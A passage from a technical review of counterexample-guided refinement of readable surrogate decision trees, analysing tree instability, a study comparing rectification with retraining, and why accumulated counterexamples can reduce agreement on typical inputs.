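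The usual tree learners are also greedy. As *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes, they choose the question that splits the data into the most uniform groups, then do the same within each group. They never revise the first question, the root, so if a few added points change it, everything below it can change too.

Take 100 loan applicants, with outputs from the boosted tree that approves only people who earn over $30,000 and have a permanent job.

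| Salary | Permanent job | Applicants | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $30,000 | Yes | 40 | Approve |
| Over $30,000 | No | 10 | Refuse |
| $30,000 or less | Yes | 12 | Refuse |
| $30,000 or less | No | 38 | Refuse |

Gini impurity, a common measure of how mixed a group is, equals $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of approvals. The learner multiplies each group's impurity by its size and adds up the results. Asking about salary first leaves one uniform group and one with 40 approvals and 10 refusals, for a total of $50\times2\times0.8\times0.2=16$. Asking about the job first leaves a group with 40 approvals and 12 refusals, for a total of about 18.5. Salary becomes the root because its total is lower.

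Suppose the surrogate is limited to one question. It approves everyone who earns over $30,000 and agrees with the boosted tree on 90 of the 100 applicants. The search returns a well-paid applicant without a permanent job. Adding this applicant raises the total for salary to 17.3, still below 18.5, so the refit produces the same tree and the surrogate still misclassifies the counterexample. Adding three such applicants raises the total to 19.6, and the job question becomes the root. The surrogate now classifies the counterexample correctly, but it approves the 12 lower-paid permanent employees it used to refuse correctly, who differ from the counterexample in both salary and job. Agreement on the original 100 falls to 88%.

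The next search finds one of those 12. Adding three applicants like that one moves the root back to salary, and the tree gets the first counterexample wrong again. If each round adds three points, the tree alternates in this way for 20 rounds. Each of these trees is wrong on the counterexample found against it, whereas a tree that kept either question at its root would have been wrong on only half of the counterexamples. The average regret over those rounds is therefore one half, with no downward trend.

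With two questions allowed, the learner can split on salary and then job, or on job and then salary, and both trees match the boosted tree exactly. The added points still change the root, but this is now a drawback only for people who had got used to the old flowchart.

Greedy learners can also miss the best tree for the data they have. Suppose the original model approves an applicant when exactly one of two facts is true, and the facts are independent and equally likely to be true or false. Splitting the applicants on either fact alone gives two groups that are each half approved, so neither split appears to help. The learner may then put an irrelevant question at the root because it scores slightly better by chance. *Decision tree heuristics can fail, even in the smoothed setting* (2021) shows that greedy learners can fail even when random changes to the input distribution break exact ties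 like this one.

The loop can still work without the guarantee. Bastani and colleagues' algorithm, VIPER, refits a greedy tree to the aggregated data in every round, giving more weight to inputs where a wrong action would do more harm, and keeps the tree that does best in cross-validation. A tree of under 1,000 nodes played the video game *Pong* perfectly, given the positions of objects rather than the pixels. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) ran similar loops for several interacting players, with trees at most six questions deep. These trees generally outperformed ones fitted once to the networks' own games. The weighting may account for part of that advantage, and game performance is a different measure from agreement with the network.

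### Instability in practice

Near-ties like the one between salary and job are common in real data. Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023), in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, explain that many different trees often predict almost equally well, so a slight change in the data can move the learner from one to another. They give the example of a physician whose model changes notably after retraining on new patients' records. Searching for the best tree overall, instead of building one greedily, reduces the instability but does not remove it. Their method measures the distance between trees by matching their paths, and uses that distance to select stable trees. Across six medical case studies, it improved stability by 38% on average and reduced predictive power by 4.6%.

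A refitted tree can differ from the old one without being worse. According to *Boosted decision trees* (2022), an introduction for physicists, trees with drastically different structures perform equally well if the training sample is large enough, but performance can vary widely when the sample is small. Someone fitting a surrogate can usually avoid small samples by having the original model label more inputs. This helps maintain agreement with the original model, but readers may still have to learn a new tree after each refit.

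The search for counterexamples also adds some instability. *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated* (2026), a study of models used in software engineering, lists both the number of labelled examples and the rule for choosing them among the causes of instability. Addressing the causes the study examined could raise stability from under 50% to over 80%. A counterexample search is a rule for choosing labelled examples, so two searches against the same surrogate can lead to different trees if they start from different random inputs.

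## Rectification against retraining on thirteen datasets

In *Rectifying Binary Classifiers* (2023), Coste-Marquis and Marquis warned that retraining a model with a corrected example added to its training data can still leave it wrong on that example. They left a comparison of retraining and rectification for later work. Audemard and colleagues, including both of them, presented that comparison in July 2026, using 13 datasets. The rectified trees always reached 100% agreement with the original model, but the design guaranteed this. The retrained trees never reached full agreement, though they were usually far smaller.

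### How the test worked

The original models were boosted trees that answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a chemical biodegrades or whether a defendant reoffends within two years. The datasets had between 286 and 6,172 examples. Audemard and colleagues tuned each boosted tree on its dataset. Each tuned model had 100 to 200 small trees, with 588 to 4,168 nodes in total, including branching points and endpoints. They kept only datasets on which the boosted tree was more accurate than the decision trees meant to imitate it.

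They used 70% of each dataset for training and kept 30% as test inputs. They trained the boosted tree on the whole training set and each of ten decision trees on a random 70% of it. They reported medians over the ten decision trees.

The experiments used two settings. With unbounded depth, the learner keeps splitting until every leaf contains training examples of only one class. With tuned depth, the tree's depth is capped at a value between 3 and 14, chosen for each dataset using the training data. The reported depths seem to leave out one level, since a tree three questions deep has at most 15 nodes and some trees with a reported depth of 3 have about 30. The cap applied to retrained trees, but patched trees could grow past it.

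Each correction began with a test input on which the decision tree and the boosted tree disagreed. A program computed a rule that covers the input and follows from the boosted tree. Patching inserted the rule into the decision tree, while retraining used it to change the training data and then fitted a new tree. The program then rechecked the test inputs and moved to a remaining disagreement. Patching stopped when no disagreements were left, and the published tables compare the two methods after the number of steps patching took.

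### What retraining adds and deletes

At each step, the retraining method adds the counterexample to the training set, along with a sample of artificial inputs that meet the rule's conditions, all labelled with the boosted tree's output. To make an artificial input, it keeps the rule's conditions and randomly sets each of the boosted tree's other conditions to true or false with equal probability. It discards impossible combinations, such as a salary above $30,000 but not above $20,000. It also deletes every training example that meets the rule's conditions but has the opposite class, then refits the surrogate tree from scratch.

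The sample size is unclear. In words, Audemard and colleagues describe it as 1% of the possible combinations, up to a limit of 100. Their formula is

$$\max\left(0.01\times 2^{\,n-|t|},\;100\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of conditions in the boosted tree and $|t|$ the number in the rule. A maximum makes 100 the smallest sample size instead of the largest. The bank dataset has 521 conditions, so even a rule with 100 of them would call for more than $10^{124}$ artificial inputs. The program presumably took the smaller of the two numbers.

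On that reading, some samples were tiny. The three "balance" datasets have 17 conditions each, so a rule that uses ten of them leaves seven open. Those seven have 128 combinations, and 1% of that is about one input. Discarding impossible combinations could shrink samples on other datasets too. If a rule leaves ten thresholds of one numerical feature open, at most 11 of the 1,024 combinations of answers are possible. Unless the program avoided impossible combinations while sampling, many refits may have added little besides the counterexample.

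If most samples reached 100 inputs, the artificial inputs soon outnumbered the real ones. Biodegradation has about 740 training examples, and its 42 steps with tuned depth would have added as many as 4,200 more. The added inputs would have followed the random settings of the conditions, not the distribution of real chemicals.

### Agreement and size

In the table, each entry for a starting or retrained tree gives its agreement with the boosted tree on the test inputs, followed by its number of nodes. The patched trees all ended at 100% agreement, so their columns give only the number of nodes.

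| Dataset | Unbounded: start | Patched | Retrained | Tuned: start | Patched | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bank | 88.76% / 512 | 12,273 | 94.17% / 941 | 90.75% / 408 | 9,322 | 94.03% / 560 |
| biodegradation | 85.01% / 183 | 76,331 | 90.85% / 339 | 86.75% / 30 | 57,826 | 76.34% / 29 |
| australian | 84.54% / 118 | 2,527 | 97.10% / 221 | 87.43% / 45 | 1,477 | 79.46% / 43 |
| bupa | 92.30% / 52 | 242 | 92.30% / 78 | 92.30% / 46 | 266 | 86.53% / 59 |
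| german | 93.33% / 76 | 1,099 | 97.66% / 105 | 95.50% / 44 | 585 | 98.00% / 45 |
| contraceptive | 71.49% / 676 | 4,543 | 94.57% / 559 | 82.57% / 24 | 1,200 | 86.19% / 29 |
| cleveland | 85.71% / 72 | 336 | 95.60% / 91 | 86.81% / 29 | 247 | 93.40% / 29 |
| compas | 86.28% / 1,022 | 465 | 99.64% / 341 | 93.25% / 63 | 193 | 91.95% / 57 |
| cnae | 98.61% / 56 | 79 | 99.69% / 53 | 98.76% / 41 | 65 | 99.69% / 41 |
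| breast-tumor | 64.53% / 96 | 799 | 77.90% / 103 | 66.27% / 148 | 603 | 84.88% / 153 |
| balance 0 vs 1 | 90.69% / 164 | 201 | 94.14% / 163 | 96.80% / 39 | 65 | 96.27% / 39 |
| balance 0 vs 2 | 91.66% / 97 | 135 | 97.05% / 113 | 93.62% / 24 | 74 | 90.68% / 25 |
| balance 1 vs 2 | 81.79% / 15 | 111 | 80.92% / 15 | 91.32% / 115 | 197 | 96.53% / 138 |

Some patched trees are much too large to read. When depth was unbounded, five of the 13 had more nodes than the boosted tree they were meant to simplify. The patched biodegradation tree has 76,331 nodes, compared with 2,222 in the boosted tree. Every retrained tree was smaller than its boosted tree.

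Compas is the only dataset on which patching shrank the unbounded trees, from 1,022 nodes to 465. The reduction probably comes from the simplification after each patch. *Rectification for Decision Trees*, a guide from the team's laboratory, CRIL, gives an example in which inserting one rule expands a compas tree from 1,079 nodes to 3,559, and simplification then cuts it to 619. The original tree therefore contained many questions that made no difference to its output. The procedure, as described, simplifies only patched trees, so the retrained trees may also contain such questions and be larger than necessary.

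Retraining was usually ahead early on. After one correction with unbounded depth, retraining had higher agreement on nine datasets and patching on three, with one tie. With tuned depth, retraining led on seven and patching on four, with two ties. Patching overtook retraining later because every patch removes at least one disagreement, while a refit can create new ones.

### Where retraining lost ground

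After retraining, the surrogate agreed with the network less than it had at the start on one of the 13 datasets with unbounded depth and on six with tuned depth. On biodegradation with tuned depth, disagreements rose from 42 to 75 of about 317 test inputs, but on "balance 0 vs 1" they rose by only one input in 188.

With tuned depth, five of the six falls were among the eight datasets with a reported depth cap of 3 or 4. The sixth, on bupa, was among the five with looser caps. Limited capacity could explain this pattern, if a small tree can fit the added points only by getting other inputs wrong. This explanation is inferred from the tables; Audemard and colleagues say only that a later refit may undo an earlier correction. The other three trees with tight caps improved, so a small tree doesn't always get worse.

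The table may have swapped the results for the two depth settings on breast-tumor and "balance 1 vs 2". In those rows, the trees listed as having unbounded depth are smaller and shallower than the tuned ones, but a depth cap shouldn't make the same learner's trees larger on the same kind of data. If the results were swapped, retraining ended below its start on none of the 13 datasets with unbounded depth and on seven with tuned depth, which would strengthen the pattern.

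Part of the contrast may come from memorisation, though. Every counterexample comes from the test inputs and joins the training data. A tree of unbounded depth fits all its training data unless two identical examples have different classes, and the deletion step removes any example that would conflict with a counterexample in this way. Each counterexample therefore stays corrected after every later refit, which raises the test score. Given enough steps, retraining with unbounded depth would also reach 100% on the test inputs, because it would run out of new counterexamples to add. A tree of capped depth cannot memorise them all. The higher scores with unbounded depth may therefore overstate how well those trees do on new inputs.

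### One refit on compas

The most striking result favours retraining. With unbounded depth, a single refit on compas raised agreement from 86.28% to 99.62% and cut the tree from 1,022 nodes to 314. The tree's and network's predictions had differed on about 254 of 1,852 test inputs. The refit reduced that to seven, whereas the first patch corrected only about 29.

The procedure as described doesn't seem able to produce this jump. Retraining adds and deletes examples only where the rule applies. A patch corrects every disagreement there, so if both methods began with the same rule, the rule covered only about 29 disagreements, yet retraining removed more than 200 others.

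The most likely explanation is that the labels changed. The first trees seem to have learned from the recorded outcomes (in this case, whether each person reoffended), not from the boosted tree's outputs. The deletion step suggests this, because an example labelled by the boosted tree could never contradict a rule that the boosted tree implies. The compas tree in CRIL's guide, which did learn from recorded outcomes, is also close to the first trees in size and accuracy. If the program switched the whole training set to the boosted tree's outputs at the first refit, the resulting tree should be much smaller and more faithful. The published procedure doesn't include such a switch, but the pattern of gains is consistent with one. With unbounded depth, the three largest gains from a first refit were on contraceptive, compas and breast-tumor, the datasets on which the boosted tree was least accurate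 and so differed most from the recorded outcomes.

If this is right, the experiment started patching from a worse surrogate than usual, because a surrogate normally learns from the original model's outputs from the beginning. With a normally trained surrogate, patching on compas would have had about seven disagreements to correct instead of 254. The gain from the first refit would also be little evidence of the value of counterexamples. Measured from the first refit, retraining lost agreement on one dataset with unbounded depth and on seven with tuned depth, so the two settings still differ.

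### What 100% agreement measures

The same 30% of the data was used both to trigger corrections and to measure agreement. Patching corrects each disagreement it finds without creating new ones, and it continued until none was left among the test inputs, so agreement had to reach 100%. A table that stored the boosted tree's output for each of those inputs would also have scored 100%.

For many datasets, the number of steps suggests that the patches did little more than such a table. On bank with unbounded depth, the trees disagreed with the boosted tree on a median of 153 test inputs, and the median number of patches needed to correct them was also 153, so hardly any patch corrected a second input. If patches rarely correct other disagreements in the test set, they will rarely correct disagreements in a new sample from the same source either. Agreement on new bank customers was probably still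 close to the initial 89%, even after the tree had grown to 24 times its original size.

With unbounded depth, the number of patches was within two of the number of initial disagreements on ten of the 13 datasets. Compas was again the exception, with 71 patches for 254 disagreements. Its records have 11 features, ten of them yes-or-no, so many defendants have identical records, and even a patch that only memorized one record would correct several disagreements. Some patches probably also corrected records that were not identical, but the published figures do not separate the two effects.

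*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) evaluates direct repair of neural networks with a more informative design. It uses one set of inputs to make the repair, a second set of similar inputs to test whether the repair generalizes, and a third set of dissimilar inputs to check for damage elsewhere. Its method is also guaranteed to score 100% on the first set, so only results on the other two are informative. For the compas and bank trees, splitting the test inputs in half and using one half only for measurement would have provided much of the same information.

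The retraining method was also basic. It gave all points the same weight and always kept the latest tree, whereas DAgger keeps every version and picks the best on validation data. Choosing among all versions of the biodegradation tree, including the first, would have prevented the fall from 86.75% to 76.34%, at least on the data used for choosing. The experiment did not compare trees of similar size either. With tuned depth, the patched biodegradation tree had 57,826 nodes and the retrained one had 29. The patched tree is too large for anyone who needs a readable surrogate, and the retrained tree could have been allowed to grow if readability didn't matter.

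It is also uncertain how far the results apply to neural networks. Rules implied by a network are harder to compute and often narrower, so each patch could correct even less. Retraining needs only the network's outputs, although the version tested here also used the rules to choose what to add and delete.

### The case for patching

The strongest argument for patching is still that a correct patch is guaranteed never to lower agreement, regardless of the test scores. Retraining can lower it, as it sometimes did with tuned depth. Audemard and colleagues also stress that patching can stop at any point, which limits the size of the tree.

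Patching was much faster as well. These are total times for all corrections, averaged over the ten trees.

| Dataset | Unbounded: patching | Unbounded: retraining | Tuned: patching | Tuned: retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bank | 13.22 s | 7,978.16 s | 4.18 s | 3,141.64 s |
| biodegradation | 8.01 s | 367.46 s | 3.59 s | 196.69 s |
| compas | 0.09 s | 142.01 s | 0.012 s | 35.65 s |
| balance 0 vs 2 | 0.0042 s | 0.29 s | 0.0047 s | 0.59 s |

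With unbounded depth, patching was between about 46 and 1,600 times faster than retraining across the 13 datasets. These figures leave out the time spent finding disagreements and computing rules. With that time included, patching took 39.74 seconds on the bank dataset, still about 200 times faster than retraining. But retraining on bank took about 52 seconds per step, which is very slow for fitting one tree to a few thousand examples. Much of that time probably went into generating and filtering artificial inputs, and a better program might close part of the gap.

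Patching also made it practical to compute explanations. Audemard and colleagues looked for a sufficient reason, an abductive explanation from which no condition can be dropped, for 100 inputs per dataset. With the boosted tree, the program failed to finish within three minutes for 85 of the 100 inputs in the contraceptive dataset and 54 in the bank dataset. With the patched trees, it always finished, and it averaged 0.55 seconds even on the huge biodegradation trees. For every dataset, patching the tree and then explaining one output took less time than the average successful explanation from the boosted tree.

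This is a good reason to convert a boosted tree into a decision tree, but not necessarily by patching. The experiments did not include explanation times for the retrained trees, which were mostly smaller and presumably at least as quick to explain. A reason computed on either kind of tree may also fail for the boosted tree, since even the patched trees are known to match it only on the test inputs.

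Converting the whole model is hard. They tried an existing heuristic that turns a random forest, another model made of many trees, into an equivalent decision tree. Even with forests of only ten trees, it finished within four hours on just two datasets. The resulting trees had 281,752 nodes for contraceptive and 7.8 million for compas. Patching avoids this conversion by correcting only the disagreements that come up.

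Rectification still needs a rule for when to stop. Audemard and colleagues suggest weighing each gain in agreement against the growth of the tree. On the biodegradation dataset with tuned depth, this rule might have rejected the first patch, which grew the tree from 30 nodes to 100 and corrected one of 317 test inputs.

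## Why accumulated counterexamples can worsen agreement on typical inputs

When trees had a tuned depth cap, retraining lowered agreement on six of the 13 datasets, even though the added points carried the original model's own labels. Correct labels are no protection if three conditions hold:

1. Counterexamples make up a larger share of the training data than of typical inputs.
2. The surrogate's capacity is too small for it to match the original model everywhere.
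3. The learner minimises average error on whatever training data it receives.

A refit then adds errors on typical inputs if doing so removes more errors on counterexamples. Experiments provide evidence on each condition, though few used readable surrogates.

### The switching point

Let $p$ be the distribution of typical inputs and $c$ the distribution of the counterexamples that the search returns. If counterexamples make up a share $s$ of the training data, those data follow the mixture

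$$(1-s)\,p + s\,c.$$

Now compare two surrogates. On typical inputs, $g_0$ agrees with the original model more often than $g_1$ does, but on counterexamples $g_1$ agrees more often. Any surrogate's agreement on the training data is $(1-s)A_p + sA_c$, where $A_p$ is its agreement on typical inputs and $A_c$ its agreement on counterexamples. The refit picks $g_1$ when this total is higher for $g_1$, which rearranges to

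$$\frac{s}{1-s} \;>\; \frac{A_p(g_0)-A_p(g_1)}{A_c(g_1)-A_c(g_0)}.$$

The left side is the number of counterexamples per typical training point. The right side is the agreement lost on typical inputs divided by the agreement gained on counterexamples.

The one-question loan tree follows this rule. Moving the job question to the root lowered agreement on typical inputs by 0.02 and raised agreement on the counterexample from 0 to 1. The switch therefore needs more than two copies of the counterexample per 100 applicants, so three copies changed the tree and one didn't.

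The rule also limits how much a refit can lower agreement on the typical training points. Agreement on the counterexamples can rise by at most 100 percentage points, so the drop on typical points can't exceed the ratio of added points to typical ones. Adding ten counterexamples to 1,000 typical points, for example, lowers agreement on the typical points by at most one percentage point. This limit assumes that the learner finds the surrogate with the fewest training errors, which greedy tree learners don't always do. It is also uninformative once there are as many added points as typical ones, and on the biodegradation dataset, artificial inputs may have outnumbered real ones several times over.

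### The pocket example

In the earlier example, the original model outputs 1 between 0.10 and 0.12 and above 0.5, and the surrogate has a single threshold. Of 1,000 typical training points spread evenly from 0 to 1, 20 lie in that first range and 380 lie between 0.12 and 0.5. With its threshold at 0.5, the surrogate is wrong on the 20 points between 0.10 and 0.12. Moving the threshold to 0.10 corrects those 20 but makes the surrogate wrong on the 380 between 0.12 and 0.5.

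Each counterexample from the pocket adds one error for the threshold at 0.5 and none for the threshold at 0.10. With $m$ counterexamples, the threshold at 0.5 makes $20+m$ errors and the one at 0.10 makes 380, so the refit moves the threshold to 0.10 when $m>360$. The counterexamples then make up about 26% of the training data, and agreement on typical inputs falls from 98% to 62%.

The first 360 counterexamples change nothing. Agreement on typical inputs then falls from 98% to 62% in one step, because no threshold between 0.10 and 0.5 ever has the fewest errors. Agreement on the training data is not a useful warning sign. It is only 72% just before the fall, and after 2,000 counterexamples it has risen to 87%, although agreement on typical inputs is still 62%.

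More capacity changes both the switching point and the cost.

| Thresholds allowed | Pocket points needed for a switch | Typical agreement before | Typical agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | More than 360 | 98% | 62% |
| Two | More than 80 | 98% | 90% |
| Three | No switch | 100% | 100% |

With two thresholds, the surrogate can output 1 up to 0.12, 0 from there to 0.5, and 1 above that. This corrects the pocket but gets the 100 typical points below 0.10 wrong. A little extra capacity therefore makes the switch happen sooner but reduces the harm it does. With three thresholds, the surrogate can represent the original model exactly. The 20 typical points in the pocket are enough for it to do so from the start, and further counterexamples only place the edges more precisely.

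The example is a bad case in one respect, because all the counterexamples come from one region and a single change corrects them all. If the threshold at 0.10 corrected only half of them and the other half stayed wrong, the switch would take more than 720 counterexamples. So a search that keeps returning to one region is more likely to cause the switch than one that finds the same number of scattered errors.

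When capacity is limited, the refinement loop tends to return to the same region. The surrogate with its threshold at 0.5 is wrong only in the pocket, so every search ends there. At 20 counterexamples per round, the threshold stays at 0.5 for 18 rounds and moves in the 19th. The next searches find errors between 0.12 and 0.5, and two rounds of these counterexamples move the threshold back. From then on it alternates, as the root of the loan tree did, so stopping the loop at an arbitrary round may give a surrogate with 98% agreement or one with 62%.

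### How a search for failures skews the data

Searching for errors can change more about the training data than where the examples lie along one axis. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) measured this with a randomised experiment. Paid workers wrote questions about short Wikipedia passages and were randomly assigned to one of two groups. One group earned a bonus for each question that a language model answered wrongly, and the other wrote questions with no model involved. Because the assignment was random, differences between the two groups' questions come from the attempt to fool a model.

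In test sets of 1,130 questions each, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of the questions that had fooled BERT, a language model from 2018. Questions beginning with "who" fell from 220 to 159, and those beginning with "what" rose from 416 to 587. BERT was probably good at questions about dates and people, so workers paid to fool it had a reason to ask about other things.

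Kaushik and colleagues then trained three language models on the questions. In one comparison, which closely resembles a refit, they added 11,300 new questions to 23,100 existing ones. The new questions were either ones that had fooled BERT or ordinary ones about the same passages. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers for RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT.

| Test questions | Existing data only | With questions that fooled BERT | With ordinary questions |
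|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the existing data | 73.5 | 72.6 | 73.0 |
| Written to fool BERT in an earlier project | 26.5 | 35.9 | 26.6 |
| SQuAD | 61.9 | 58.2 | 66.6 |
| TriviaQA | 47.5 | 38.8 | 48.0 |
| SearchQA | 39.7 | 28.2 | 36.0 |
| DROP | 37.2 | 43.3 | 40.2 |

The last four rows come from a collection of 12 test sets from varied sources. Adding the questions that fooled BERT lowered RoBERTa's score on ten of the 12, while adding the same number of ordinary questions raised it on eight. DROP is an exception, but this is consistent with the pattern because its creators also wrote its questions to defeat a model.

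Results were similar when the models were trained without the existing data. RoBERTa trained only on questions that had fooled BERT beat RoBERTa trained only on ordinary ones by about 6 to 10 points on three adversarial test sets. BERT scored 3 to 14 points higher on all 12 varied sets after training on ordinary questions than after training on the same number of questions that had fooled it. Adding the questions that fooled BERT to the existing data still raised its score on ten of the 12 sets.

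Much of the harm came from keeping only the questions that fooled BERT. Kaushik and colleagues also tried a random sample of all the questions workers wrote to fool it, including those it answered correctly. Adding this sample to the existing data gave RoBERTa higher scores on all 12 varied evaluation sets than adding only the questions that fooled BERT, and nearly the same scores on adversarial sets. This supports adding every input that the surrogate reaches, as DAgger does.

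This study is less relevant to typical inputs than the 12 test sets suggest. Typical inputs correspond to questions from the same source as the existing data. On those, the questions that fooled BERT lowered RoBERTa's score by 0.9 points, compared with 0.5 for ordinary questions. People also supplied the answers, so some labels may have been wrong, which is not a risk with a surrogate's counterexamples.

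*aipsy-judge* (2026) describes a more direct problem with skew, in a project closer to imitation. Its developers used distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, to build a judge of the psychological safety of chatbot conversations. Only about 17% of the items were failures, so the developers included each failure three times in the training data. Most failures concerned advice or personal boundaries, so boundary failures rose from 17% to 36% of the training data and advice failures from 6% to 13%. The judge began marking these kinds of failure indiscriminately, and its overall score fell below that of the model the developers had started from. Oversampling only the rarer kinds of failure solved the problem. The repeated items were examples of a rare output, not counterexamples, but accumulated counterexamples can skew training data in the same way.

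Difficult data can also be varied. In *Adversarial Data Collection* (2025), people disturbed the scene while recording demonstrations for a robot to imitate, which made each recording more varied. In both still and changing scenes, a model trained on these demonstrations was more robust than one trained on five times as much ordinary data. By contrast, the workers in the question-answering study had a financial reason to keep using whatever fooled the model.

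### Models with room for the exceptions

RoBERTa lost less than a point on questions from the original source, although a third of its training data consisted of questions that another model had answered incorrectly. By the switching rule, additions on that scale could have lowered its score by up to 49 points. A large network can usually fit the exceptions without getting much worse on other inputs, so the trade-off in the pocket example need not arise.

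In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) saw performance on typical inputs worsen as they added counterexamples over repeated rounds. They trained squeezeDet, a neural network that finds cars in road scenes, on 1,500 computer-generated images. Their program placed the cars in each image, so the correct answers were known. It searched for images on which the detector's precision (the share of its detections that were real cars) or recall (the share of cars it found) was below 0.75. They added half of these images to the training data and kept the rest for testing. In each of three rounds, they tried adding counterexamples equal to 8%, 17%, 35% and 50% of the number of original images.

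On the original 750 test images, the detector's precision was 0.985 before any images were added to its training set. The 12 retrained versions had precision between 0.983 and 0.997, and recall improved in all 12. Counterexamples also became harder to find. The first round of searching took about six hours, the third took 26, and Dreossi and colleagues stopped the fourth after more than 50.

Earlier corrections held up less well in the third round. On the first round's test counterexamples, precision rose from 0.70 before retraining to 0.86 for the best second-round version, but the four third-round versions scored only 0.71 to 0.84. A model can therefore perform well on ordinary inputs even though some old errors have returned.

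The variety of the counterexamples also mattered. In a separate comparison of search methods, one method kept shifting its search towards regions that had already produced errors. Retraining on the counterexamples it found raised average recall on test counterexamples by 6 points, compared with about 14 points for methods that sampled more widely.

The detector is old, but its ability to absorb counterexamples is not unusual. In *Learning What to Fail On*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2026) retrained RoBERTa to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using a mixture of original data and generated sentences that it had misclassified. Accuracy on SNLI, a standard benchmark for this task, rose from 88.5% to 92.6%. Their program limited how many failures it added and learned to avoid kinds that damaged performance on ordinary data, so failures did not accumulate without restriction.

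Neither experiment involved imitating another model or using a surrogate that a person could read. Transformer Programs are readable, because these small neural networks have a restricted design that allows them to be converted automatically into Python code after training. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained some to count how often each symbol occurs in a list. One program scored 100% on a random test sample but answered six when given seven copies of the same symbol. It counted the seven copies correctly but could not output seven, because no training example had that answer.

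Lee and colleagues then checked a second program of the same size on all 335,922 possible inputs. It failed on 42, each containing a symbol that appeared six or seven times. Inputs with such high counts make up less than 0.1% of all possible inputs, but they made up about 45% of the examples generated for retraining. All five retrained networks still answered every possible input correctly. Like the surrogate with three thresholds, these networks could represent the right answer everywhere, so fitting the rare cases did not reduce their accuracy on typical ones.

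Accumulating counterexamples can also help when the readable model has no tight size limit. In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026), language models write regular expressions, which are patterns that accept some strings and reject others. Given only a few examples, the models tended to write long patterns that fitted little else. More counterexamples ruled out these patterns and led to more general ones. Groups of related counterexamples worked even better because they showed more clearly where a pattern went wrong.

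A surrogate is most likely to be able to represent the exceptions when it is the same type of model as the original. Khouna and colleagues found that decision trees and random forests were easier to copy with surrogates of the same type. Someone who wants a readable tree in place of a neural network can't use a surrogate of the same type.

### Correct points can mislead a surrogate with enough capacity

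Correctly labelled counterexamples can reduce agreement even when the surrogate has enough capacity to match the network exactly. Suppose the pocket surrogate may use the three thresholds it needs, but typical training points are sparse, and the two nearest the pocket are at 0.05 and 0.17. The search finds a counterexample at 0.11. The data do not determine exactly where the new thresholds should go, and the fit places them midway between neighbouring points, at 0.08 and 0.14. The surrogate now outputs 1 over a stretch three times as wide as the pocket. This corrects 2% of typical inputs but makes another 4% wrong, so agreement falls from 98% to 96%.

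*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie et al., 2020) shows exactly when this happens in linear regression. To put numbers on its three-feature example, suppose the original model outputs $x_1+x_3$, so $x_2$ has no effect. Among typical inputs, the features are uncorrelated, $x_1^2$ averages 0.1 and $x_2^2$ averages 1.

The only training point is $(0,0,1)$, with output 1. Many linear formulas fit it, and the learner picks the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, which is $x_3$. This surrogate ignores $x_1$, so its average squared error is 0.1.

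Now add the input $(1,1,0)$, correctly labelled 1. The smallest coefficients that fit both points give

$$0.5x_1+0.5x_2+x_3.$$

The new surrogate is right on the added input, but that input doesn't show which of the first two features produced the output, so the learner has split the weight equally between them. Because $x_2$ is irrelevant and varies a lot, the average squared error is now $0.25\times0.1+0.25\times1=0.275$, nearly three times what it was.

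More generally, let the original model's first two coefficients be $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, with a positive sum, and let $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ be the average squares of the first two features. The added point raises the error exactly when

$$\lambda_2(\theta_1-3\theta_2)>\lambda_1(3\theta_1-\theta_2).$$

Raghunathan and colleagues extend this to any number of features and added points. Write $v$ for the change that the added points make to the surrogate's coefficients, $w$ for the part of the original's coefficients that is still missing afterwards, and $\Sigma$ for the matrix of average products of features. The error falls by

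$$v^\top\Sigma v+2w^\top\Sigma v.$$

The first term is never negative, but the second can be, and the error rises when their sum is negative. In the example they are 0.275 and −0.45, so the error rises by 0.175. The error cannot rise if the training points together determine every coefficient. Here, adding $(1,0,0)$ to the training points would determine every coefficient and bring the error to zero.

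This kind of harm comes from having too little data, and it should fade as data accumulate. Raghunathan and colleagues saw the same trend in neural networks that classify small photographs. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it, had lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 95.2% to 87.3%. The gap narrowed as the number of labelled training images grew. Accuracy recovered to 91.8% when they added 500,000 unlabelled images and used an ordinarily trained network to guess the labels. For a surrogate, the network it imitates can supply those labels.

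There is still no simple way to tell beforehand whether a particular set of added examples will help. *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation* (2026) derives formulas for the error of another kind of regression after arbitrary augmentation, but practitioners can't yet use them as a test on their own data. Its simulations suggest that augmentation often helps, mainly by making the fit depend less on the particular sample.

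A large model can also fill a gap in its training data with a rule that fits most of the counterexamples. In *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, Qi and Wang (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B, which answers questions about images, on 12,000 pairs of yes-or-no questions where it had got at least one question in each pair wrong. They mixed these with an equal amount of general training material, much of it answered beforehand by the model itself. Before training, three other AI models checked the labels of the failures, because 37 of 100 failures in an audit had wrong labels.

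Retraining raised overall accuracy from 87.4% to 92.4% on questions chosen regardless of whether the model had failed on them. The gain came from questions about the relative positions of objects. Accuracy on negated questions, such as whether there is no toaster in the picture, fell from 88.7% to 79.7%, even though the retrained model corrected 88.9% of the negation failures that Qi and Wang had held back for testing.

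Accuracy fell only on negated questions about absent objects, from 88.0% to 65.9%. These made up half of the negated test questions but only 6.1% of those in training. Accuracy improved for objects that were present. Qi and Wang's analysis suggests that the model had learned to respond to negated wording with the answer that fits a present object.

Choosing training questions at random did not prevent this kind of damage. The model's accuracy stayed at 96.0% on whether an absent object exists, but fell from 72.0% to 16.0% on negated questions about an absent object's position. Only eight of the 2,400 negated training pairs were about the position of an absent object.

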